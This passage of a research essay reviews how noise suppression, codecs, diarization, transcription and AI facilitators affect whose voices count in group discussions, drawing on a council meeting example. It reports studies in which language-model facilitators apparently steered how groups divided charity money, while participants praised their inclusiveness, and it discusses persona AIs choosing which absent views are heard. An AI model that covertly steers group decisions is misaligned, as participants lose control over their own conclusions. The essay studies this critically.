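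$$L = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

Say one group of speakers supplies 95 percent of the training data and another supplies 5 percent. A change to the network lowers the first group's loss by 0.02 and raises the second group's by 0.30. The average loss changes by $0.95 \times (-0.02) + 0.05 \times 0.30 = -0.004$. Training keeps the change because the average fell, even though it hurts the smaller group fifteen times as much as it helps the larger one. Training methods that give more weight to the worst-served group could reject the change.

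Training sets are often narrow. Giraldo, Peiro-Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech Enhancement Performance Across Demographics and Languages*, point out that a very widely used one has just 28 speakers, nearly all aged 20 to 24. They took four neural suppressors trained on it and ran them on 141.5 hours of speech that volunteers had recorded in seven languages. Quality scores were best for speakers aged 20 to 40 and generally fell with age. A simpler suppressor that doesn't learn from data showed no such decline on two of the three scores. This suggests that the decline comes at least partly from training, not just from any tendency of older speakers to have worse microphones.

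Hou and colleagues found that noise suppression worked less well for people with Parkinson's disease, which can affect speech. They trained suppressors on healthy Spanish speakers, then tested them on 50 people with Parkinson's and 50 without. On SI-SDR, the measure of cleanness used in the hearing-device research, one suppressor improved healthy speech by 4.2 decibels and the patients' speech by 2.8. After further training on recordings from both groups, the improvements were 9.0 and 8.3 decibels. This halved the gap but didn't close it, even though the added data had equal numbers of patients and healthy speakers, so the mix of training data can't be the whole explanation.

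### Differences by voice, gender and language

Some speech is harder to clean than other speech at the same noise level. Hou and Kodrasi, in *Influence of Clean Speech Characteristics on Speech Enhancement Performance*, took 1,600 two-second samples from eight English speakers and 1,600 from eight Spanish speakers. They mixed each sample with four kinds of background noise at three levels and ran four suppressors on the results. The best predictor of improvement was the strength of the formants, the vocal tract resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. The quarter of English samples with the strongest third formants improved by 2.3 to 3.1 decibels more than the quarter with the weakest, depending on the suppressor. In Spanish the difference was 0.8 to 2.5 decibels.

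Samples from the same person also varied widely, so the differences don't depend only on who is speaking. The test may understate the problem for Pratt, because Hou and Kodrasi set the noise level relative to each sample, so softer voices were tested with softer noise. In a council chamber, the ventilation is equally loud whoever is speaking.

Results on gender are mixed. In *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders*, Monir, Magron and Serizel (2025) simulated a hearing aid with four microphones and tested three suppressors. When voice and noise were equally strong at their sources, leftover noise across whole utterances did not differ significantly by gender. When the researchers analyzed consonants and vowels separately, they found that the suppressors had cleaned women's speech about 3 decibels better, except for sibilants, such as "s",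 and affricates, such as "ch", where the difference was not significant. Speech recognition programs then got 27 percent of women's words wrong and 32 percent of men's, but with less noise this difference was not significant.

Giraldo and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Men's recordings scored higher than women's on all three quality scores for three of their four neural suppressors. However, these scores measure the quality of the finished recording, not how much suppression improved it. Men also scored higher on two of them after the simpler suppressor, so some of the gap may come from the original recordings or the scoring programs. The two studies don't support a general claim that suppression favours either gender.

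Which languages fare best under noise suppression depends on whether one measures how good the speech sounds or how well its words survive. With every suppressor Giraldo and colleagues tested, English, the language of the training data, scored highest on two quality measures, but two other measures showed much smaller differences between languages. To check the words, they counted recordings in which a speech recogniser made more errors than it normally would. The suppressor with the best sound quality had more of these recordings than the simple method in six of the seven languages, including English (29.6 versus 26.4 percent). Spanish and Catalan scored lower than English on sound quality, but their words survived better.

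### Codecs and accents

After suppression, a codec compresses the sound to send it over a network, which can also degrade some voices more than others. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*, compressed recordings of 630 American speakers and scored the results with ViSQOL, a program that estimates quality by comparing a recording with the original. Telephone codecs preserved men's voices better than women's by more than one standard deviation, a very large gap. For Opus, a codec common in video calls, the gap was 0.80 standard deviations at 6 kilobits per second and 0.23 at 24. A woman who phones in to a meeting may be at a disadvantage that would mostly disappear if she joined by video with a good connection.

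In a separate set of recordings, EnCodec, a neural-network codec, preserved speech in Romance languages somewhat better than speech in Germanic ones. Altwlkany and colleagues found no meaningful differences by age, American dialect, race or education with any codec.

Some evidence also suggests that processing can leave an accent intact. In *Noise Be Gone*, Parra (2024) added noise to recordings of eight Spanish speakers from Madrid and Lima, then restored them with a neural network. The vowels "e" and "i" kept nearly the same acoustic shape. Speakers from Madrid had a shorter "s" than those from Lima, and this difference remained after restoration. These results are reassuring, but the study covered only three speech sounds and one program.

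Some users believe noise suppression has changed how they sound. In a thread on Zoom's forum, *Zoom noise suppression effect seems to be creating a "lisp" for some users* (2023), the first poster guessed that suppression was clipping the beginnings of "s" sounds. Others were still complaining in January 2025. Nobody in the thread tested the cause, which could have been a microphone or the connection. The guess is plausible because an "s" is a burst of hiss, and Monir and colleagues note that such sounds are hard to distinguish from background noise.

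### Suppressors that generate speech

A gain can only turn sounds down, whereas newer generative suppressors learn what clean speech is like and produce new sound to fit the noisy recording. They can restore a consonant that noise had masked, but they can also produce the wrong one. *PASE* (2025) distinguishes errors that change the words from errors that change whose voice it seems to be. *ArtiFree* (2025) lists as errors inserted and substituted speech sounds, spurious breathing and weakened high frequencies. If a generative suppressor turned Pratt's "eighteen" into "eighty", Hale might hear the wrong number perfectly clearly.

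In *AuraSE* (2026), one version of the noise suppressor raised estimated sound quality from 2.1 to 3.2 out of 5, but word errors rose from 9.9 to 12.5 percent and a score for similarity to the speaker's own voice fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Giving the model an automatic transcript reduced word errors to 8.8 percent, lower than for the noisy recording, but the similarity score recovered only to 0.76.

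The usual quality checks can miss such errors. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) reports that both software and listeners sometimes miss invented speech when they rate a recording without the original. In *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement*, Yamauchi, Murata and Seki (2026) used the probabilities the model assigned to its own output to catch errors that ordinary quality filters had missed. Hale has neither the original recording nor the model's probabilities.

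### How sound quality affects judgements of a speaker

The psychologist Brian Scholl once found himself siding in an online faculty meeting with a colleague he usually disagreed with. According to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*, this colleague was calling from a professional-grade home studio, while the one Scholl normally agreed with was using an old laptop's microphone.

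*Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment* (Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl, 2025) reports six experiments in which more than 5,100 people each heard one short recording, either clear or tinny. The speaker, whose voice was human or computer-generated, was applying for a job, looking for a partner or describing a car accident. The words were the same in both versions, and some listeners had to transcribe the recording to show that they had understood it. People who heard the tinny version rated the speaker as less intelligent, credible, hireable and desirable as a partner.

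These effects were modest. In *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, Barnstone (2025) reports that hireability fell by 0.35 standard deviations for a human voice and 0.43 for a computer voice, while perceived intelligence fell by 0.20.

Barnstone also repeated the hiring experiments with 248 people and found no significant effect. Average hireability was 68.4 out of 100 for clear recordings and 66.5 for tinny ones. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 3-point advantage for tinny sound to a 9-point advantage for clear sound. That range includes both zero and the 7.5-point difference in one of the original experiments, so the replication weakens the finding without refuting it. People who heard the tinny version said they understood slightly less, so lost words may explain some of the effect.

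A newer experiment supports the original result. Schütze, Biberger and Reber (*Subjective and Objective Employability for Degraded Speech in Video-Mediated Job Interviews*, 2026) showed 299 people videos of AI-generated job candidates speaking German, with high, medium or low sound quality. Employability ratings were 6.4 points out of 100 lower with low-quality sound than with high-quality sound. Ratings for medium and high quality did not differ significantly. This suggests that a suppressor can roughen a voice a little without harming how the speaker is judged, and that ratings fall only when the sound is clearly bad.

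Voting on a bridge is more like serving on a jury than rating a job candidate, since jurors also weigh what several people tell them. Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021), in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, found that poor audio led people to rate witnesses less favourably and give their evidence less weight. If this carries over to council meetings, bad sound could lower Hale's opinion of Pratt and reduce the weight given to his figures.

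One explanation is that listeners blame the speaker for the effort of listening. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* (2023), people rated speakers as less warm and competent when they were harder to understand or took more effort to follow. The relationship was similar for native and non-native accents. Knowing about the bias may not be enough to overcome it. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* (2018), researchers warned people not to let technical quality affect their ratings, but candidates in the better-quality videos still received higher ratings.

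### Glitches that remove no words

Suppression errors are often brief, so research on short faults in video calls is also relevant. *Video-call glitches trigger uncanniness and harm consequential life outcomes* (Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson, *Nature*, 2025) reports eight experiments, supplementary studies and two analyses of real calls. In several experiments, the researchers placed the freezes in pauses between words, so viewers missed nothing the speaker said. In a simulated health consultation with 497 participants, 77 percent were confident about working with the health professional after a smooth call, compared with 61 percent after a glitchy one, according to Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025).

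Brucks and colleagues attribute the effect to uncanniness, the eerie feeling viewers get when a glitch breaks the illusion of being face to face. Glitches did no harm when the viewer was looking at a shared screen instead of a person. Columbia Business School's *Video call glitches can cost you job or your freedom* adds that the damage was more closely related to how unnatural a glitch felt than to whether it affected sound or picture. Some freezes of under a second were more unsettling than longer ones. The only remedy the researchers have found is a quick joke about the connection, according to Michigan Public's *Your glitchy video calls may make people mistrust you* (2025). A speaker has to know about the glitch to joke about it, and Pratt can't hear what the suppressor does to his voice.

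In transcripts of 472 online parole hearings, boards granted parole in 60 percent of hearings without glitches and 48 percent of hearings with them. All the applicants used the same institutional internet connection, so the researchers consider the glitches essentially random. But they identified glitches from mentions in the transcripts, and a long or difficult hearing gives people more time to encounter and mention one. The parole figures are therefore weaker evidence of causation than the experiments. None of these studies tested noise suppression errors, so it is unclear whether a clipped consonant feels uncanny the way a frozen face does.

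### Why suppression may still help the worst-equipped speakers

Someone defending suppression could reply that without it, listeners hear background noise, which also hurts speakers. In *Can a noisy venue be bad for comedy?* (2025), people found the same jokes by the same comedian less funny with café noise in the background. A person who joins a meeting from a crowded kitchen on a cheap laptop has much more to gain from suppression than someone in a quiet office with a good microphone. Schütze and colleagues' results strengthen this argument, because if the penalty applies mainly to clearly bad sound, raising the worst audio to a middling level would remove most of the penalty.

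Suppression can also help people with speech disorders. De Groot, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech*, studied dysarthria, a condition in which weak or paralysed muscles make speech less clear. Small groups of listeners rated single words before and after processing. The best suppressor raised quality ratings at every level of severity. In one collection of recordings, ratings for the least intelligible speakers rose from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5.

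Scores for typical speakers in the same collection rose from 3.2 to 4.4, however, so the gap between the two groups grew from 1.5 points to 2.1. Better-sounding speech also wasn't always easier to recognise. A speech recognition program transcribing whole sentences by speakers with dysarthria got 23 percent of characters wrong in the original recordings and about 40 percent wrong after suppression.

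The reply is strongest for differences in equipment. Suppression removes much of the disadvantage of a noisy room, but it can disadvantage a voice that the training data hardly covers. Pratt has a quiet voice and speaks in a chamber with loud ventilation, so he is exposed to both effects. Only comparing the processed sound with the original can show which is larger for him.

### From a worse voice to less influence

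There is evidence that suppressors damage some voices more than others and that listeners think less of people who sound bad, but not that those people lose influence as a result. The suppression studies measure signals, transcripts or sound quality, mostly with research models rather than the software in meeting products. The judgement experiments use deliberately degraded sound and mostly ask for ratings of one speaker at a time. Neither shows whether a deployed suppressor changes who persuades whom in a group.

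Even the middle step depends on how bad the sound gets. Schütze and colleagues used ViSQOL to score one of Walter-Terrill and colleagues' tinny recordings at 2.37 out of 5. Schütze and colleagues' own low-quality videos averaged 2.13, and their medium-quality ones 4.68. Altwlkany and colleagues reported averages of around 2.5 for Opus at its lowest setting, close to the range where ratings fell, and around 3 for the most common telephone codecs. The comparison is rough, because the recordings differed and ViSQOL scores predicted employability ratings only weakly. But it suggests that ordinary telephone and low-bandwidth connections can approach the quality that lowered speakers' ratings in the experiments.

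A direct test would randomly assign groups to hold a discussion through a real meeting product with suppression on or off. Each member would know a fact that the others lacked, and researchers would count how often each person's fact entered the group's decision. If $I$ is that rate, the unequal effect on soft-voiced speakers is

$$(I_{\text{soft, on}} - I_{\text{soft, off}}) - (I_{\text{strong, on}} - I_{\text{strong, off}})$$

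A negative result would mean that suppression had shifted influence toward people with strong voices. This could happen even if suppression helped everyone, as with the listeners' ratings of dysarthric speech.

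## How AI facilitators affect live discussion

A facilitator can change whether anyone makes a remark at all, while a camera or noise suppressor changes only how the remark reaches other people. For example, the council's program moved the meeting on to costs before the fire chief could answer Ibarra.

The main experiments on AI facilitators use text chat. Because everyone sees the same words, researchers can study the content and timing of the facilitator's messages more easily than in a noisy room.

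### What a language-model facilitator decides

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for the facilitators that the team tested at Google DeepMind. At each step, the model reads the chat and fills in a form that participants don't see, recording the number of messages since it last spoke, how close people's proposals are, and whether it should respond. Its instructions are to speak rarely and to stay silent if unsure.

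One version, which I'll call diagnostic, must also pick the group's main problem from a list of six and choose a remedy. If one person has gone quiet, the remedy is to invite them to speak. If the group is stuck between two proposals, the remedy is to look for a compromise. If people have agreed without giving reasons, the remedy is usually to check that they really agree.

The diagnostic facilitator recorded hasty or unexplained agreement 636 times and uneven participation 277 times. It posted only about 880 messages, so it often diagnosed a problem without posting anything. Participants could reasonably dispute these diagnoses, since three people who settle a question in a minute may have agreed too soon or may have had an easy question.

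A model that summarizes a chat has to choose which proposals to repeat, whose names to attach to them, and whether to end with an open question or a request for everyone to confirm.

### A moderator that follows rules

Software can run a discussion with far fewer judgements of this kind. Stanford University's platform for online deliberation hosts video discussions for small groups, ideally of 8 to 15 people, and more than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe its usual rules:

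- Microphones stay off until someone clicks a button to speak. If another person is talking, the newcomer joins a queue that everyone can see.
- A turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock.
- Someone who has been silent for three minutes gets a private prompt to speak.
- Any participant can call a private vote on moving to the next topic. It passes if more than half of those responding, and at least two people, agree.
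- If the group hasn't moved on by 120 percent of the allotted time, the software moves it on. People already in the queue speak first.

Under these rules, Pratt could have used the interrupt button to say "the limit's eighteen", and the fire chief, once in the queue, would have answered before the topic changed. Early testers preferred this queue to a weighted one that was slightly more equitable but less transparent.

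The platform curates what participants see, although it doesn't summarise, correct false statements or seek consensus. Organisers choose the arguments for and against that appear beside the video, and some of the private prompts mention whichever of these the software estimates the group has discussed least. Two people can therefore get different prompts, but both can open the full list.

The prompts make people more likely to ask to speak. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) compared 27,899 prompts with 5,222 occasions when the software randomly skipped one. People asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4 percent of the prompts and 6.4 percent of the skips. Prompting therefore increased requests by 65 percent, but this was only about one extra request for every 25 prompts. A person's first prompt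 had the largest effect, and by the fourth there was no effect.

GPT-4 rated what people said after a prompt about as highly as what they said after a skipped prompt. That comparison excluded statements under 100 characters, so it wouldn't have counted a remark as short as Pratt's.

Two trials also offer some evidence on whether the platform changes opinions differently from a human moderator. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong summarise a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal found mostly similar results. The trials suggest that the platform's queue steers opinions no more than a trained moderator does, but neither included an unmoderated group, so they can't show how much either one steers opinions.

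### Dividing real money among charities

Parisi and colleagues tested their facilitators by recruiting 879 people (a few of whom took part twice) to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Groups of three completed three rounds, with three charities in each. In every round, members divided a budget privately, chatted for up to five minutes, then divided it privately again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout.

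The first study had 204 people in 68 groups. It compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each given the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second study had 675 people in 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had one round with a facilitator that mainly summarised, one with the diagnostic facilitator and one with no facilitator, in random order.

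The main outcome was consensus, which the researchers measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad \text{score} = 75\alpha + 25$$

Here $D_o$ is how much members' figures for the same charity differ, and $D_e$ is how much they would differ by chance. Complete agreement scores 100, chance agreement scores 25, and the researchers set any negative score to 0. The table gives averages from the second study.

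| | No facilitator | Summarising | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score during the round | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in messages per person | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

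Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. There wasn't much room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement.

But the facilitators did appear to change how groups divided the budget. Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations, received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the diagnostic facilitator than with none. That is about a sixth of what it would receive in an equal three-way split. The consensus score can't detect this kind of steering, because a group that agrees on 20 percent scores the same as one that agrees on 30 percent.

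The 5.5-point gap is good evidence that steering can happen, but the study would have to be repeated to establish the exact size of the effect. The researchers report the gap as highly significant (p < 0.001), which would survive a correction for testing nine charities under two facilitators. However, they call the analysis exploratory, and they chose their sample size to detect changes in consensus. They compared final allocations rather than changes from people's first private ones, so some of the gap could exist because people in one condition already liked the charity more. Members of each three-person group also influenced each other, so a test that treated them as independent observations would make the result look more certain than it is.

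### How repeating a proposal might steer a group

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered by restating people's proposals. Repeating an unusual split can make it an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements toward it, and can make it look more legitimate than it did when one person typed it.

One chat from the first study shows how this could work. Bear (participants had animal names) wanted to give 40 percent to each of two animal charities and 20 percent to housing for orphans. Alligator preferred 50 percent for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. The facilitator restated both proposals. When Bear said that 50 each would be fine too, the facilitator repeated that split and asked whether everyone was comfortable with it. It asked twice more until all three participants had said yes, then announced a unanimous decision, about a minute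 and a half after Alligator's first message. The facilitator had also invited people to argue for giving the orphans something. Badger mentioned only after the announcement that the government already contributes a lot to child services, which might have been worth discussing earlier.

Anchoring could plausibly explain that chat, but it doesn't fully explain the overall result. Unusual proposals can be high or low, so repeating them would lower one charity's average only if most were low. The summarising facilitator, which mainly restated what people said, also shifted less money away from Global Fund for Women than the diagnostic one, which mostly asked questions. Perhaps asking for reasons hurts a charity whose work is harder to describe. In one unfacilitated chat, a participant objected that the women's charity was too vague. Nobody has tested either explanation by randomly varying which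 proposals a facilitator repeats.

An older television experiment provides stronger evidence that reported opinion can sway people. Some broadcasters of election debates show a moving line, called "the worm", that tracks the approval of a small panel of undecided voters. For *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) randomly divided 150 students between two lecture theatres and showed each group the live broadcast of a British debate on 29 April 2010 with a fake worm added. One of the researchers controlled both worms, using software that tilted one in favour of Gordon Brown and the other in favour of Nick Clegg.

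Among students who saw the pro-Brown line, 47 percent thought Brown had won and 35 percent thought Clegg had. Among those who saw the pro-Clegg line, 79 percent thought Clegg had won and 9 percent thought Brown had. The lines also affected which candidate students preferred as prime minister and how they intended to vote. Only 13 percent were sure that someone had manipulated the line, and the pattern was the same among students who hadn't suspected manipulation.

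Both lines were biased against the third candidate, David Cameron. Few students in either theatre thought he had won, although respondents to larger polls widely judged him the winner. The students' preferences might simply have differed from the wider public's, so Davis and colleagues also polled 61 others on the same campus who had watched the debate elsewhere. Their verdicts were split much more evenly among the candidates.

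A facilitator that tells group members they have "a strong preference" is also reporting their opinion back to them while they are still forming it. The comparison is limited because the on-screen line was deliberately false and stayed up for most of a 90-minute debate, and viewers couldn't answer back. Still, it supports the concern of facilitators Beacock and Saltz interviewed that showing participants a live overview could steer them.

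### Feeling included and being included

Participants in the charity experiment liked having a facilitator. When those who preferred one explained why, 90 comments about the summarising version and 106 about the diagnostic one mentioned inclusion, such as that it "made sure everyone was heard". Inclusion was the most common theme across the two versions combined, although people praised the summaries of one and the questions of the other more often than they mentioned inclusion.

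However, participation did not become more equal. The variance in messages per person barely changed, and people wrote about one message fewer per discussion. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". In the ratings they gave straight after each round, people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. The impression of greater inclusion emerged later, when they explained which round they had preferred.

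"Illusion" may be a little strong. Without a facilitator, each person sent an average of five messages, and members typically differed from that by only about one and a half (a variance of 2.22), so a facilitator had little imbalance to correct. Message counts also don't measure whether somebody acknowledged what participants said, which they might reasonably value. But the result does show that people's praise for a facilitator's inclusiveness is poor evidence that quieter members spoke more.

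The first study gives another reason to be careful about judging facilitators by their popularity. Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while its three human participants together wrote 116. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote less than half as much as Gemini, and people in its groups sent slightly more messages, yet it was the least popular of the three facilitators. Developers who train models on people's preferences could therefore end up rewarding talkative facilitators that leave less room for participants.

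The charity experiment had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether a human would have done better. Its discussions lasted five minutes, which is very little time for a quiet person to warm up or for a group to notice that it has been steered. The researchers chose that length to resemble quick team meetings and committee votes, for which hardly anyone would hire a facilitator.

### Facts that only one person knows

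Equal participation matters most when a quiet person knows something the others don't. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, examined this using a hidden-profile task. In this kind of task, the group together has enough information to find the best option, but each member's share points to a worse one.

The experiment had 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Across all 30 facts about the cities, with each favourable fact counted as 1 and each unfavourable fact as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only about half of the facts, and on the facts any one member saw, Myloria scored highest, with 3 points against 1 or 2 for Eldoron. Members could discover that Eldoron was better only by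 pooling what they knew.

The researchers randomly assigned groups to get no help, a single message encouraging people to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitator was a participant with no special training, who received the same core instructions as the model to make sure everyone was heard and keep track of pros and cons. The software called on GPT-4o every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it, so the model didn't have to decide when to speak.

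The main outcome, which the researchers registered before collecting data, was the number of different facts each group mentioned. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Neither the human facilitator nor the single message produced a significant gain.

| Share of groups | No help | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
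| All five members contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Eldoron scored highest on the facts mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The last row shows that groups with GPT-4o chose the best city no more often, even though they heard more facts. The differences in this row aren't statistically significant, and with about 70 groups per condition, the experiment was too small to measure them precisely. A simple 95 percent interval for GPT-4o against no help runs from 23 points worse to 6 points better, so a large improvement looks unlikely but a small one is possible.

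A facilitator that brings out facts doesn't necessarily get people to reconsider. The last two rows show that in 63 percent of the groups with GPT-4o, members had mentioned enough facts for a simple tally to favour Eldoron, but only 23 percent of the groups chose it. Choices depended more on what people had said about Myloria, the city everyone had favoured at the start, than on what they had said about its rivals. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members may have interpreted new facts in the light of their first impressions.

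These results seem to conflict with the charity experiment, where facilitators didn't make participation more equal. The tasks explain much of the difference. In the charity groups, everyone had the same information and most people were already talking, while in the hidden-profile groups, a silent member could leave the others unaware of a fact. The facilitators also behaved differently. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators, and this may be how it drew people in.

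Some participants said being singled out reminded them to share more, but others felt pressured or found that it disrupted the conversation. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, while the humans' averaged 9. Groups rated GPT-4o better at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting.

This suggests that a facilitator that asked Pratt what he knew would have a good chance of getting the number eighteen into the council's discussion. But councillors who had already made up their minds about the bridge might not give it enough weight.

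### Speaking for people who aren't there

A facilitator can only draw out views that somebody in the group holds. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues built an AI that brings in outside views. It is meant to counter group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology started with a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. They grouped similar respondents and had a language model turn each group into a persona with a background, opinions and typical arguments. During a discussion, the AI compares the chat with the personas and picks one whose perspective seems to be missing. It then looks up evidence in a prepared collection of documents, shows participants a card describing the persona, and argues from that point of view.

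Sixteen master's students, in four groups, took part in two chat sessions. They discussed compulsory home insulation and other energy improvements in one session and offshore wind farms in the other. One session used the persona AI, and the other used an AI that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The chat paused every two and a half minutes for the AI's message.

Most groups' average opinion became more moderate with the persona AI, but with the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. Students also rated the persona AI higher for bringing in persuasive arguments that the discussion lacked (5.17 versus 3.98).

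Four groups are far too few to settle anything, and Xia and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive". The experiment also had no session without an AI. Like-minded groups often become more extreme on their own, so the two that did may not have been responding to the consensus-seeking AI. The experiment does raise a reasonable concern about facilitators that look for common ground, because the common ground in a one-sided group is also one-sided.

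Personas bring a different risk, because the model chooses which absent people the group hears from and what they would say. Xia and colleagues warn that both choices could be biased. The card does tell participants that an AI is presenting an outside view, whereas the system tested by Lee and colleagues hid a junior member's message among its own. But an openly labelled persona can still steer the discussion. If the council's program had introduced a patient waiting for an ambulance, it would probably have moved the discussion in the opposite direction from a driver crossing the weakened bridge.

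## What survives in transcripts, summaries and group statements

Software can also misrepresent people who did attend a discussion. It turns what they said into a transcript, condenses the transcript into a summary, and sometimes drafts a statement of what the whole group thinks. Each step works from the output of the one before, so a remark dropped at one step rarely reappears later.

The table gives invented examples of what could happen to "the limit's eighteen", Pratt's reply to Dunne about the forty-ton trucks, even if a microphone had picked it up clearly.

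| Step | Dropped | Merged | Given to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarization | The software finds no speech in that second | Pratt and another man both become "Speaker 3" | The software labels the remark as Dunne's |
| Transcription | The words are missing | Pratt's and Dunne's overlapping words become one garbled sentence | Pratt's words land in Dunne's line |
| Summary | No mention | "Residents raised technical concerns" | "Vu questioned the weight limit" |
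| Group statement | "We believe the bridge can carry heavy trucks" | "We all want a safe bridge" | "We all accept an eighteen-ton limit" |

If each step preserved nine in ten remarks like this one, and errors at each step were independent, about two thirds would survive all four ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). But a remark that is hard for one program is often hard for the next, so the same people's remarks are probably lost repeatedly. Other participants can give the software another chance to record a remark by repeating it, for example if Ibarra says "Pratt just told us the limit is eighteen tons".

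### Who spoke and what they said

Diarization usually has three stages, as Tevissen, Boudy and colleagues explain in *Towards Measuring and Scoring Speaker Diarization Fairness* (2023). A detector finds stretches of speech. A neural network converts each stretch into an embedding, a list of numbers that characterises the voice. A clustering program then groups stretches with similar numbers and gives each group a label, such as "Speaker 3".

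The detector can easily miss a one-second remark, and the network has very little sound from which to compute an embedding. If the embedding is poor, the software may assign Pratt's remark to Dunne, who was talking just before and after him. The transcript would then show Dunne saying that forty-ton trucks cross every day and that the limit is eighteen.

The standard measure of these mistakes is the *diarization error rate*:

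$$\text{DER} = \frac{T_{\text{missed}} + T_{\text{false}} + T_{\text{confused}}}{T_{\text{speech}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{missed}}$ is the amount of time when someone spoke and the software detected nobody, $T_{\text{false}}$ is the amount of time when it detected a speaker who wasn't talking, and $T_{\text{confused}}$ is the amount of time it assigned to the wrong person. $T_{\text{speech}}$ is the total speaking time. Because the software's labels are anonymous, evaluators first match them to the real speakers in whatever way gives the fewest errors.

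For transcription, the usual measure is the *word error rate*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

People spoke $N$ words. The software replaced $S$ of them with wrong words, left out $D$ and added $I$ words that nobody said.

Like the scores for speaker-tracking cameras, both measures give a short remark almost no weight, whatever it contributes to the discussion. In a meeting with 3,000 seconds of speech and 8,000 words, omitting Pratt's remark would add about 0.03 percentage points to the diarization error rate and 0.04 to the word error rate. Writing "eighty" instead of "eighteen" would add about 0.01 points to the word error rate, the same as writing "a" instead of "the".

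### Whose words the software gets wrong

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 studies of speech software. Speech recognition systems make significantly more errors for speakers of African American English and regional dialects than for speakers of varieties that developers treat as standard. They often fail badly for people who stutter or have dysarthria. Lin and colleagues add that readers may blame the speaker for garbled text and think them less intelligent, much as listeners do when the audio is tinny.

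An earlier study, *Fair or Fare?* (Dubois, Holliday and colleagues, 2024), tested the automatic captions of seven social media and videoconferencing platforms on 194 hours of talks by 846 TED speakers. The captions were less accurate for men and for people whose first language wasn't English. The platforms may have improved since then, but TED talks are also an easy test because one person speaks clearly from a stage without interruption.

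Figures on diarization are older still. In 2023, Tevissen and colleagues ran an open-source system on thousands of recordings in which one volunteer read one sentence, so the right answer was always a single speaker. The system found no speech in 13.2 percent of sentences with 10 to 30 characters (such as "The limit's eighteen," which has 20), compared with 1.1 percent of those with 30 to 50 and practically none of those over 70.

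The system also sometimes split one person into several speakers. In a discussion, this makes one person's argument look like unconnected remarks from different people. The system correctly found a single speaker in 93 percent of women's recordings and 88 percent of men's. By accent, the figure was 91 percent for American speakers, 85 percent for Indian, 83 percent for African and 68 percent for Singaporean (with a margin of error of 7 points for the Singaporean figure). Results showed no clear pattern by age.

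Newer systems may do much better, and Tevissen and colleagues point out that the results depend on the speech detector and clustering program used. Their recordings also had only one speaker each, so the test couldn't measure how often software attributes one person's words to another.

### Why a summary drops a point made once

If the transcription is perfect and the software has to condense 8,000 words into 250, the summary has one word for every 32 in the transcript. If each remark got space in proportion to its length, Pratt's three words would get about a tenth of a word. His point can survive only if the software identifies it as more important than its length suggests.

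Popularity also works against him. Imagine that the summary has room for $k$ points and that $n_i$ people raised point $i$. To reflect as many people's contributions as possible, a summariser would choose the set $A$ of $k$ points that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in A} n_i$$

The solution is to take the $k$ most popular points. If five people mentioned lost trade, four traffic, three safety and only Pratt the weight limit, a three-point summary omits the limit. Language models don't explicitly apply this rule, but training can push them toward it. If developers reward summaries according to readers' average ratings, a summary that pleases most readers will score higher than one that includes a lone dissenter. Training on average error favours common voices in noise suppression in the same way.

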